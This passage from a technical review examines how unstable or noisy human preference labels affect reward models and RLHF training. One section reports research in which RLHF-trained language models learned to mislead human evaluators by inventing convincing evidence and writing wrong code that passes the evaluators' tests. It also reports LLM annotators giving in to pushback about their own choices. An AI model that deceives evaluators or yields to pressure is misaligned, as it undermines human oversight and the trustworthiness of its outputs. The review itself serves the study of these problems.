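A developer could instead look for the time of the change and restart training from there. Suppose someone chooses A in 15 of the first 20 showings of a pair and in 5 of the next 20. A model with a single rate predicts 50% throughout, while a model with a break predicts 75% and then 25%. The second model makes the observed answers about 190 times as likely, which is strong evidence of a break if the developer chose where to look beforehand. Searching every possible date increases the risk of a false alarm, so it requires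 stronger evidence. Finding a break doesn't reveal its cause, which could also be a new interface or an influx of new annotators.

If the inconsistency is random, a loss that tolerates noise is more suitable. One version assumes that a fixed share of labels, such as 10%, are reversed, which limits the effect of a label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction. If the model scores A above B by 5 and the annotator chooses B, the gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.99 under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and 0.05 under the noise-tolerant loss with a 10% error rate. Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) developed a noise-tolerant form of DPO for cases where the developer knows the error rate.

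A reward model's tolerance of labeling errors becomes a weakness when an annotator really changes their mind. If four fifths of the labels come from before the change, the model can keep predicting the old preference, as if the newer labels were errors.

| Method | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recency weighting | Newer labels are a better guide to the target preference | Later labels are careless, or preferences are stable and data is scarce |
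| Sliding window | Labels older than a fixed age are no longer useful | The window is much longer or shorter than the current stable period |
| Change detection | Preferences switch between stable periods | Change is gradual, or there are too few labels to find the break |
| Noise-tolerant loss | Errors are random and their rate is roughly constant | People have changed their weights |

Later work accepts that rewards can go out of date but explores other remedies. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that penalising a system for moving too far from a trusted starting model limits the damage from an outdated reward but doesn't correct the reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers someone's current preferences from a few example comparisons, so developers needn't retrain it each time those preferences change.

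That method also uses response times, which can help reveal how strongly someone prefers an option. The paper proves that adding them lets the model recover weights that it could not identify from choices alone. In a long labelling session, though, people may answer faster because they have practised, as Broukhim and colleagues' participants seem to have done. A model that does not account for practice could treat these faster answers as signs of stronger preferences.

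### Choosing questions after an abrupt change

In active learning, an algorithm also uses earlier answers to choose the next pair to ask about, usually one whose answer it can't yet predict. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues compared two such algorithms with choosing pairs at random, using simulated people who gave each feature a weight and always chose the option with the higher score.

Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions and changed their weights once along the way, in one of four ways. Some kept only their most important feature, some kept one randomly chosen feature, some went from using one feature to using them all, and some switched to entirely new weights.

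Before the change, both active algorithms were more accurate than random questioning. Their accuracy afterward depended on the number of features and the timing of the change. With five features, the better algorithm usually recovered well. When people narrowed to their most important feature after ten questions, it overtook random questioning again within another ten. When they switched to entirely new weights, this took up to twenty questions.

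With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, recovery was much slower. When people began choosing by their most important feature alone, both active algorithms did no better than random questioning for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. The algorithms had chosen their earlier questions to learn weights that no longer applied, and they kept using the old answers to choose new questions.

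These results apply to abrupt changes, which may be rare. A switch to entirely new weights within 50 questions is far more drastic than the average change in the kidney study over several days. The learners also counted old and new answers equally, which would slow recovery even with random questions. Keswani and colleagues suggest dropping early answers or counting them less, but did not test either.

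In the same simulations, the better active algorithm still beat random questioning when the researchers added noise to the difference in scores, but it lost its advantage in most cases when they drew slightly different weights for each question. A person whose priorities fluctuate from one question to the next may therefore be harder to learn from than one who makes occasional slips, even if neither changes in any lasting way.

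### Which preference to follow

If an annotator's preferences have changed, a developer has to decide whether the model should follow the earlier or the current ones. Son and colleagues favour the current ones. This makes sense for predicting the annotator's next choice, because even a tired annotator's latest answers may be the best guide to it, but it makes less sense if the model will make decisions on the annotator's behalf after they have rested.

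In their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues argue that whether to trust a person's earlier or later answers depends on why the person changed. Some participants came to rely on fewer features. If they did so to save effort, their earlier answers are a better guide, because they were still considering all the information when they gave them. If they did so because they had worked out what mattered to them, their later answers are better.

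Hoeffler and Ariely's view that preferences settle with experience is a reason to follow an annotator's later answers over the earlier ones. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) give another reason in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*. They argue that constructing a preference is not irrational in itself. Its rationality depends on how people do it, and the set of options can give them useful information. For example, an annotator who learns from fifty answers that factual errors are common has good reason to start checking for them.

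But a later preference can also be a product of the labelling task. The job-offer experiments suggest that people adjust how much weight they give each factor to fit choices they are already making. The tweet graders lowered their standard for proper nouns after seeing how often the model failed to meet it. They may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or they may have got used to poor work. Always following the latest preference would mean accepting the lower standard in either case.

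Sometimes neither set of answers is good enough. For participants who kept using many features and gave unstable answers, Keswani and colleagues consider asking more questions until their preferences settle. These participants may instead have been weighing each case carefully. If so, a developer could use their current preferences and show them where their answers conflict. Averaging the two sets of answers would be hard to justify without knowing which explanation is right, because the result could be a preference the person never held.

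The most direct solution is for a developer to show annotators their two conflicting answers to the same pair, ask which they now endorse and why, and record "neither" if they remain undecided. People can invent reasons afterwards, and the kidney participants' explanations did not always match their choices. Even so, an explanation such as "I stopped reading the last two features" would give the developer a reason to discard an answer, which the choice alone could not.

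## Shifts in which pairs are asked about

A model's accuracy can fall even if an annotator's preferences and concentration never change, because the pairs can get harder. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator chooses their favoured option 88% of the time when its score is 2 points higher and 62% of the time when it is half a point higher. Suppose that in the first week of a project four fifths of the pairs have a gap of 2 and the rest a gap of 0.5, and that by the last week the proportions have swapped. A model whose scores exactly matched the annotator's would predict 83% of the labels correctly in the first week and 67% in the last.

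Repeating questions would not reveal the cause if the project repeated only recent pairs. Two answers to the same pair match 79% of the time when the gap is 2 and 53% of the time when it is 0.5, so self-agreement would also fall if the recent pairs had smaller gaps. A researcher might then conclude that the annotator was tired. A drop in the choice scale from 1 to 0.25 on pairs with a gap of 2 would have the same effect on the answers as a switch to pairs with a gap of 0.5.

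A real reward model would lose more accuracy than a perfect one because, as Pukdee and colleagues showed, it also has more trouble ranking options with close scores. Suppose its estimates of the score difference have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It would pick the annotator's favoured option in 98% of pairs with a gap of 2 but only 69% of pairs with a gap of 0.5. It would therefore match 86% of the labels on the pairs with the wider gap and 55% on the closer ones.

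The two outputs in a pair can get closer during a project because an algorithm selects pairs whose labels it can't predict, or because the AI system improves until its outputs are hard to tell apart.

### Algorithms that look for uncertain answers

Labels are expensive, so developers often try to ask only about informative pairs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using people's comparisons of one- to two-second clips. They fitted several reward models to different samples of the labels, then asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They call this method a crude approximation, and it worsened performance on some tasks.

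Pairs chosen this way may be easy at first, since models trained on few labels can disagree about a pair that any person would find obvious. Once the models have learned the obvious distinctions, they tend to disagree mainly about close pairs. The software in the Dutch railway survey probably also shifted its questions toward close pairs, because it skipped pairs whose order it could already infer.

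Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, looked for uncertain answers more directly. Their algorithm sampled 500,000 pairs of robot movements and selected batches of ten to ask people about, favouring the pairs whose answers were hardest to predict. The simplest version could fill a batch with near-duplicates, so they developed others that also made the ten questions differ.

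Volume removal, the rule behind that work, has a more basic flaw. It rates a question by how evenly the robot's predictions split between the two answers. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible rating. The person is equally likely to pick either option, so the split is perfectly even, but the answer contains no information about what the person wants. In the paper's less extreme example, a robot that can move at up to 10 metres per second asks someone to choose between speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

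Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with a rule that chooses the question with the greatest expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights were known

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. Suppose the earlier answers make it equally likely that a person's scores favour A by 2 or B by 2. The robot's prediction is 50–50, so the first term is 1 bit. The person will choose whichever option they favour 88% of the time, so 0.53 bits of uncertainty remain and the gain is 0.47 bits. If the scores favour A or B by only 0.5, the prediction is still 50–50, but the gain is just 0.04 bits. Volume removal rates the two questions equally, although the first provides about eleven times as much information.

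Bıyık and colleagues then tested both rules on people, with 15 participants in two simulated tasks and 12 working with a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had chosen them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. Volume removal also produced more pairs that people couldn't tell apart, and the difference was significant in both simulations. Since each person answered both kinds of question in the same sitting, neither tiredness nor a change of preference can explain the difference. However, the researchers did not check whether participants would give the same answers again.

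Even the information-gain rule can produce fairly hard questions. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, compared it with a rule based on how bad a mistake would be. For each pair of routes, their algorithm calculates how much worse off the person would be if the robot took one route when the other was best for them. It then presents the pair with the largest potential loss, after allowing for how plausible each route is given the earlier answers.

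In tests of the two rules, simulated people with fixed weights made choices according to the Bradley-Terry formula. In a three-lane driving task, they chose the route they really preferred 94% of the time under the maximum-regret rule and 84% under the information-gain rule. The figures were 96% and 92% in a version with more features, and 99% for both rules in a task where a robot moved between two places. If a project switched rules halfway through the driving task, its label accuracy could therefore change by ten percentage points even with the same annotator.

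Accuracy also changed within a single run of ten questions. Both rules began with easy questions, and the simulated people made more errors later. Under the maximum-regret rule, accuracy dipped at the fourth, eighth and tenth questions, when the two routes were very similar. Wilde and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the algorithm had almost finished learning. If so, the labels became less accurate because the algorithm had learned enough from earlier ones to ask about similar routes.

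The easier questions did not slow learning. On the basic driving task, the two rules led to about equally good routes, and with more features the maximum-regret rule did better. The study included no real annotators, who might also find some questions hard for reasons a score gap doesn't capture.

### Which pairs are worth a label

Recent papers on language models disagree about whether developers should look for near-ties. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are informative to ask about because they are the most ambiguous pairs. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend pairs that differ moderately in reward and also cover a wide range of features.

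Shen and colleagues base their advice on Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of labels would pin down the reward model's weights. If the score depends on a single feature, one pair contributes

(difference in the feature)² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance of choosing A. The product p × (1 − p) is highest for a tie, at 0.25, and falls to 0.10 when the score gap is 2. But options with close scores also differ little in the feature, which makes the squared term small. If the feature's true weight is 1, a pair with a gap of 0.5 contributes 0.06 and one with a gap of 2 contributes 0.42. The contribution peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the annotator chooses their favoured option 92% of the time, and it falls to 0.17 at a gap of 5.

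When a reward model uses several features, a predicted tie can be very informative. Suppose one answer is 3 points more accurate, the other is 3 points briefer, and the model gives the two features equal weight. The model then predicts a tie, and the annotator's choice helps show which feature matters more to them. The model would also predict a tie between two almost identical answers, but choosing between them would reveal almost nothing. An algorithm that selects pairs only because they are near-ties treats both pairs the same.

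But the informative kind of tie gives the annotator strong reasons on both sides, and Flanigan and Si argue that people in this position may answer arbitrarily. The pairs from which a reward model could learn most about trade-offs may therefore be the ones with the least stable human answers.

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, using two conversation datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Rules that used Fisher information produced the most accurate reward models, with the least variation between runs. They worked even better when the researchers collected labels in small batches and retrained the reward model after each one. But another reward model supplied the labels, so the experiments don't show how reliably people would label the chosen pairs.

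Other results suggest that careful selection may bring little benefit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random selection with an active method for online DPO, in which a language model learns from comparisons of its own latest answers. The active method selects prompts on which the language model is uncertain, then filters the pairs by their estimated difference in reward. The paper concludes that random selection is hard to beat, and notes that simple methods can be surprisingly competitive when the underlying model is already strong.

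A pair's usefulness may also depend on how developers use the label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tests methods for selecting pairs both on reward model benchmarks and on the performance of language models trained with the labels. One existing method avoids annotation by pairing an answer from a large model with one from a small model and assuming that the large model's answer is better. The paper found that this method worked well only for DPO.

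Some algorithms choose the annotator as well as the pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that do this because one person's answer to a comparison can be more informative than another's. Such methods could make annotators' agreement scores misleading. If an algorithm sends the closest pairs to the annotators it rates as most reliable, those annotators may have the lowest scores.

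Choosing pairs at random avoids these problems, as well as the slow recovery that some active algorithms showed after preferences changed. But the pairs will still change if the system that produces them is changing.

### Collecting new labels as the system improves

Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout training. When they instead collected all the labels at the start, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had no labels for behaviour that first appeared later in training.

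Language model developers have therefore changed the pairs on purpose. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic and Meta typically had crowdworkers judge the latest versions of two of their early chatbots every week. For Llama 2, Meta started with 1.5 million existing comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout. This would have made the training data shift less, but the new labels still came from new kinds of pairs.

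*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains why developers pay for new labels. The initial model's outputs mostly receive low rewards, so a reward model trained on them becomes less reliable as the outputs improve. Labels on the improved outputs can correct its scores for them.

Anthropic's evidence supports collecting new labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers preferred a model trained with several rounds of labels to an earlier one trained on a fixed dataset. The newer model also had about 20% more data and better training settings, but the data from repeated rounds also did better in a further comparison between two training runs. Dong, Xiong and colleagues write in *RLHF Workflow* (2024) that other researchers have widely reported large gains from this approach. They themselves used a preference model instead of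 annotators because most open-source teams can't afford to keep collecting human labels.

These results show that new labels can improve the final system, but they don't show whether annotators answer as consistently in later rounds as in earlier ones. Outsiders can't easily check, because companies rarely publish their labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with all its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

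As answers improve, pairs get closer only if the answers also become more alike in quality. If the score of every answer rises by 3, the gaps stay the same and the annotator is as consistent as before. The answers may well become more alike, since the Anthropic paper warns that RLHF tends to make a model's outputs less varied. If the score gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, the best possible model would match about 78% of the labels. If the standard deviation halved, it would match about 68%.

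### Ten rounds of labels for a simulated walker

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, followed human labels through ten rounds of training. They trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run, with a separate policy (the program that controls its movements) for each task. The figure first moved at random and then explored without any goal. After 10,000 steps of training, and every 20,000 steps after that, the researchers selected 200 pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed.

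Fifty people judged each pair. They could say that one clip was a better example of the task, that the clips were equally good, or that they couldn't tell. The most common answer became the label, and the researchers used 100 labelled pairs from each round to update the reward model. The final round came at 190,000 steps, and training continued to 500,000 without new labels.

For comparison, Metcalf and colleagues trained other policies on synthetic labels, which always favoured the clip that earned more reward under a formula written by the task's designers. The researchers tested every policy with the same formula. The table shows each policy's return, which is its reward as a share of the reward earned at the same stage by a policy trained directly on the formula.

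| Task | Labels | 20,000 steps after the first round | Average up to the last round | Average after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | Human | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Stand | Synthetic | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Walk | Human | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Walk | Synthetic | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Run | Human | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Run | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Human labels did better than synthetic ones after the first round, when both covered the same clips. Metcalf and colleagues think this was because people called many of the early clips equal, while the formula behind the synthetic labels always ranked one clip higher. A forced choice between two clips of aimless flailing could train the reward model on a distinction that doesn't matter. The policy trained directly on the formula had also barely started learning, so the high early returns don't mean that the figure could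 already run.

Policies trained on human and synthetic labels earned similar returns on average until the last round, when those trained on human labels fell behind on all three tasks, especially standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggled to judge the clips once the figure came close to the target behaviour.

The labels give mixed support to this explanation. Agreement between annotators, measured by a version of kappa for groups of raters, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If the clips had become harder to tell apart, agreement should have fallen. The paper interprets the rise as a sign that the task got easier, which conflicts with its claim that the task got harder.

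Random errors on close pairs would also have had a limited effect, because each label combined 50 votes. If each person had a 62% chance of choosing the better clip, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. Only much closer pairs, or a mistake that many people shared, would have produced many wrong labels.

Agreement between human and synthetic labels did not fall steadily on all three tasks either. In the first round, they matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Agreement fell in the second round, sharply for standing and running and less for walking. In the last two rounds, it fell again for walking but rose slightly for the other two tasks. Standing had the largest gap in returns at the end, so the late changes in agreement do not correspond to the late changes in performance.

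Individual fatigue is an unlikely cause. The labels came from 2,033 people, who gave 138 each on average and could stop whenever they liked. Widespread careless answers would have lowered agreement between annotators, but agreement rose. One person gave 1,897 labels and may well have got tired, but they cast only one of the fifty votes on any pair they judged. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so the study can't measure how stable each person's answers were.

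The annotators may have used a different standard from the formula. Synthetic labels had an advantage because the formula that produced them also scored the final policies. The formula may not capture what people mean by walking. In one example of the walk learned from human labels, both feet leave the ground at once, which technically makes it a run. Policies trained to walk on human labels still earned 80% of the reference return after the last round. The researchers did not ask people to judge the finished behaviours, so a lower return doesn't show that people would like them less.

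The gap opened after labelling had stopped, when the reward models were scoring movements unlike those in their training data. Another possible explanation, then, is that the models trained on human labels scored these unfamiliar movements less accurately, even if the last labels were as good as the first.

Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether dropping the hard pairs would help. Using labels from the first round, they trained policies on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or a random 100. For walking, the returns were 0.56, 0.49 and 0.87, respectively. Random selection was also best for standing, while high agreement was slightly better for running (1.08 against 1.01). The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the lowest returns on every task, but agreement on a pair was not a good guide to how useful it was for training the reward model.

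### Outputs that mislead the people who judge them

When two options are close in quality, the closeness can lower an annotator's accuracy to 50% at worst. Accuracy can fall below 50% if the worse option looks better. Training could make such cases more common, because it rewards a system for outputs that people approve of, even if those outputs are wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a reading task and a programming task. For the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people each had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write tests and run the code. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without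 knowing which was which, and nobody saw the same question twice.

For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because the students relied on similar tests when checking code.

| Task and source of reward | Errors before RLHF | Errors after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
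|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the outputs more often after training, although the outputs were hardly more accurate. With the reward model trained on judgements of arguments, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing and more than noise from close decisions can explain.

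Reduced effort can't explain the increase in errors either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Errors also increased for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting.

Wen and colleagues found that, on the reading task, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. On the programming task, the models wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. Such an output could fool an annotator every time they saw it, so their answers might be perfectly stable but still wrong.

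The main dispute is whether ordinary RLHF would have produced these outputs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task did not receive the passage. The language model received such a short extract that it lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

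Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general preferences, but they used a newer language model, supplied the missing text and added step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the text but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, while the newer model or the added reasoning may explain why training stopped making the answers worse.

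Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check a long source. That is true of some labelling work, but the original paper did not mention this reason, and the reason doesn't explain why the language model also had to work without most of the passage.

The criticism weakens the finding about the evaluators less than it weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain models for the programming task, where they found that about 35% of the prompts had been cut short. The human evaluators made more mistakes on the outputs Wen and colleagues showed them, with no sign that they were trying less hard. It is unknown how often a well-run project would produce such outputs.

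## What unstable labels do to a reward model

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which option a reward model scores higher, not on how much higher. Random label errors mostly affect the size of the gap between the scores, so accuracy can stay steady while the scores become less informative.

### Random flips shrink the gaps but keep the order

Suppose an annotator chooses A over B with probability p, and random errors then reverse a share e of all labels. A label can favour A because the annotator chose A and the label survived, or because they chose B and the label flipped. The chance of a label favouring A is therefore

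p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

This chance is (1 − 2e) times as far from one half as the original chance. If e is below one half, the annotator's favourite remains the favourite, but by a smaller margin.

If p is 0.8, the Bradley-Terry score gap is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Flipping 22% of labels at random lowers p to about two thirds and halves the gap to log 2, or 0.69.

| Labels flipped | Chance a label favours A | Fitted score gap | Chance most of five labels favour A |
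|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 94% |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 89% |
| 22% | 67% | 0.69 | 79% |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 72% |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 61% |

With unlimited labels, the model would rank A above B in every row. With limited labels, a smaller gap makes the order harder to establish, because estimation error doesn't shrink with it. For close preferences, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the share of labels that flip. The factor is about 3 when 22% of labels flip and 25 when 40% do. A smaller gap does no harm in itself, since best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, and in reinforcement learning a developer can compensate by weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

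*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a related result for DPO and similar methods. If the preferred and rejected answers are easy to tell apart and data is plentiful, the error rate on new pairs stays close to zero until the flip rate nears 50%. In the paper's formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 pairs brings the tolerable flip rate about eight times closer to 50%. When answers are harder to tell apart, the model needs far more data. The proof covers only the early part of training.

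Longer training can remove this protection, because a network that sees the same labels many times can memorise the wrong ones. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to pick the larger of two handwritten digits, going through 10,000 pairs a hundred times. With the usual Bradley-Terry loss, flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy from 90% to 74%, possibly because the network memorised the flipped labels.

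### Flips that depend on the pair

The order of the responses is guaranteed to survive label flips only if every pair has the same chance of a flip. Suppose A scores 2 points above C, B scores 1 point above C, and nobody compares A with B. A is a long answer, so annotators reverse 30% of their labels when comparing it with C, but only 5% when comparing B with C. The labels then favour A over C 65% of the time and B over C 71% of the time. The model fits A at 0.63 points above C and B at 0.89, so it ranks B above A. This happens even though neither flip rate is near one half, and collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the model more confident in the wrong order.

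In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated label flips that depended on features such as answer length. They trained a small language model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on labels they had not flipped. Ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 68% to 59% with 20% of labels flipped, and to 52% with 40% flipped. At 40%, the best of three existing methods designed for noisy labels reached 54%. The simulation is harsh because it flipped every pair whose calculated flip probability exceeded 0.8, so certain kinds of pair always had the wrong label. Real annotators' errors would probably be less regular.

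### Fifty people and 200 swapped choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) argues that real preference labels contain structured errors of this sort. Its first experiment tested for choice blindness, in which people don't notice that someone has swapped their choice for the alternative. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. Half of the choices were followed by a page that showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the participant to explain why. For each person, four of these ten pages showed the answer they had rejected.

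Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps and missed 91% (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine people missed all four of their swaps. Of the 182 explanations given for missed swaps, 42 drew on the swapped-in answer, 69 drew on the answer the person had originally chosen, and 71 were too vague to match to either. In one of the 42, a person who had chosen an answer about why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus praised the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, for being "specific and accurate".

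Wu takes the result as a challenge to the assumption that annotators' preferences are stable, but the swaps took place after participants had recorded their labels. Missing a swap therefore does not show that the first label was wrong, or that the person would answer differently if asked again. The 69 explanations based on the original answer suggest that some people remembered what they had liked about it.

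Many of the pairs may also have been closely matched. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and Wu's selection rule allowed two answers to share most of their wording. Someone with almost no preference between two similar answers has little reason to object when they are swapped.

People may also notice a swap without mentioning it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs and secretly swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When later told about the swaps and asked to identify them, they picked out 83% of those they had not reported and rarely picked choices that had not been swapped. Their pupils had also widened at both reported and unreported swaps. Most of those who never reported a swap said they had thought the wrong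 pictures were part of the experiment.

The effect was weaker in a second experiment, where 23 people saw black-and-white photographs of faces and later identified 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Some of Wu's participants also described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, including nine who had not objected to any at the time. Chatbot answers might resemble either kind of picture, so we can't tell from Grassi and colleagues' results how many of Wu's participants noticed the swaps.

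Wu considers silent detection irrelevant because an annotator who notices a swap and says nothing leaves the same corrupted label as one who doesn't notice. This applies only to platforms that alter people's choices, and ordinary platforms keep the original click. Wu also cites evidence that people shown a choice they didn't make may later prefer it, which would matter if an interface displayed the wrong answer by mistake. Researchers need to repeat the comparisons to learn whether the labels themselves are stable, as in the small study where people gave the same answer 68% of the time. Wu lists such a test as future work.

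Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, released in 2024 and 2025, that could replace human annotators. When calmly told that they had chosen the other answer, nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time. Some models relied on their written reasoning to spot the error. For example, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52% when its first reply contained only its choice. When the experimenter openly disagreed and asked the models to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time.

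### Training on deliberately flipped labels

To test how corrupted labels affect a reward model, Wu randomly flipped the labels on 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu then trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion) reward models on the pairs for a single pass. According to curves fitted to the results, the average score gap halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma-2.

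DeBERTa's pairwise accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. Flipping half the labels, which removes all the information in them, lowered accuracy by only 17.4 points, so the loss at 30% was about a quarter of the accuracy the model had gained over guessing. Wu's description of accuracy as "virtually unchanged" is fair only at the lower rates.

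The flip formula can account for DeBERTa's halving point but not Gemma's. For a single pair, the flip rate that halves the gap is r(1 − r), where r is the choice probability at half the original gap. DeBERTa's 16.3% would fit pairs on which people choose the favoured option about 94% of the time, and such pairs contribute most to the average gap. Gemma's 32.6% is above the formula's maximum of 25%. One possible reason is that a single pass of training may not bring a model to its best-fitting scores. Gemma's figure also depends on the shape of the fitted curve, because Wu tested no flip rate between 30% and 50%.

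Wu tested every model on the same 8,552 pairs without changing their labels. A project with unstable annotators would usually have unstable test labels too. If a model matches 63% of the original test labels and 30% of those labels then flip at random, it will match only about 55% of the resulting labels. That drop is large enough to see, but a team that had never had better labels would have no higher score to compare with.

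The corrupted models also relied more on superficial cues. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. A developer could check this correlation without a clean set of labels.

Wu then chose which 30% of the labels to reverse by the pairs' score gaps. Reversing the labels with the smallest gaps removed nearly everything both models learned, while reversing those with the largest gaps left most of it intact. DeBERTa's predictions differed from those of the model trained on the original labels on 40% of test pairs after the small-gap reversals and 23% after the large-gap reversals.

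This result is surprising because reversing a label changes the loss gradient with respect to the score gap by exactly 1, whether the pair is close or clear. The effect on the model therefore depends on how much the two options' features differ. Close pairs usually differ less, yet Wu suggests that they have a disproportionate influence on training. In a model with one feature whose differences follow a bell curve, reversing the closest 30% of pairs would barely change the fitted weight, while reversing the clearest 30% would make it negative. A network with many features could behave differently, for example if the close pairs had large feature differences that cancelled out in the score. Other researchers should reproduce the finding before a project relies on it.

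Reversing every close pair also differs from ordinary indecision, in which a person picks each option about half the time. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes a more realistic simulation that makes flips likely on close pairs and rare on clear ones. The training methods it proposes held up well under this noise.

In the last experiment, Wu used the corrupted models for best-of-N sampling. For each of 200 prompts, the corrupted model picked the best of up to 64 answers, and a model trained on the original labels scored its choice. The benefit over a random pick shrank as the flip rate rose, from 0.335 points with the original labels to about zero when half the labels were flipped, as expected, since the labels then contain no information. These scores measure how closely each model resembled the one trained on the original labels, not whether people would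 like its choices.

Wu also points out that every corrupted model gave higher scores as the number of candidates grew, which creates an illusion of progress. The highest of 64 random numbers also tends to exceed the highest of eight, so rising scores from the model that selects the answers are not evidence that the answers are better.

Artificial flips also differ from the inconsistency that repeat tests measure. Real annotators change their answers mostly on close pairs, which the Bradley-Terry model allows for, whereas uniform flips make clear preferences look close. The rate of changed answers is also not the same as a flip rate. If 32% of answers change, the flip rate could be 20% if people always had a firm preference, or zero if the pairs were close.

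### Losses that allow for noise

Developers can try to correct for flips during training. *PORT* (2026) groups recent methods into those that soften the labels, those that filter out suspect pairs and those that give suspect pairs less weight. The noise-tolerant DPO of Chowdhury and colleagues instead subtracts the expected effect of the flips, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its formula:

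corrected loss = [(1 − e) × L(chosen over rejected) − e × L(rejected over chosen)] / (1 − 2e)

L is the usual loss for a label. A label is correct with probability 1 − e and flipped with probability e. These two cases contribute opposite errors, which cancel on average and leave the loss that clean labels would have produced.

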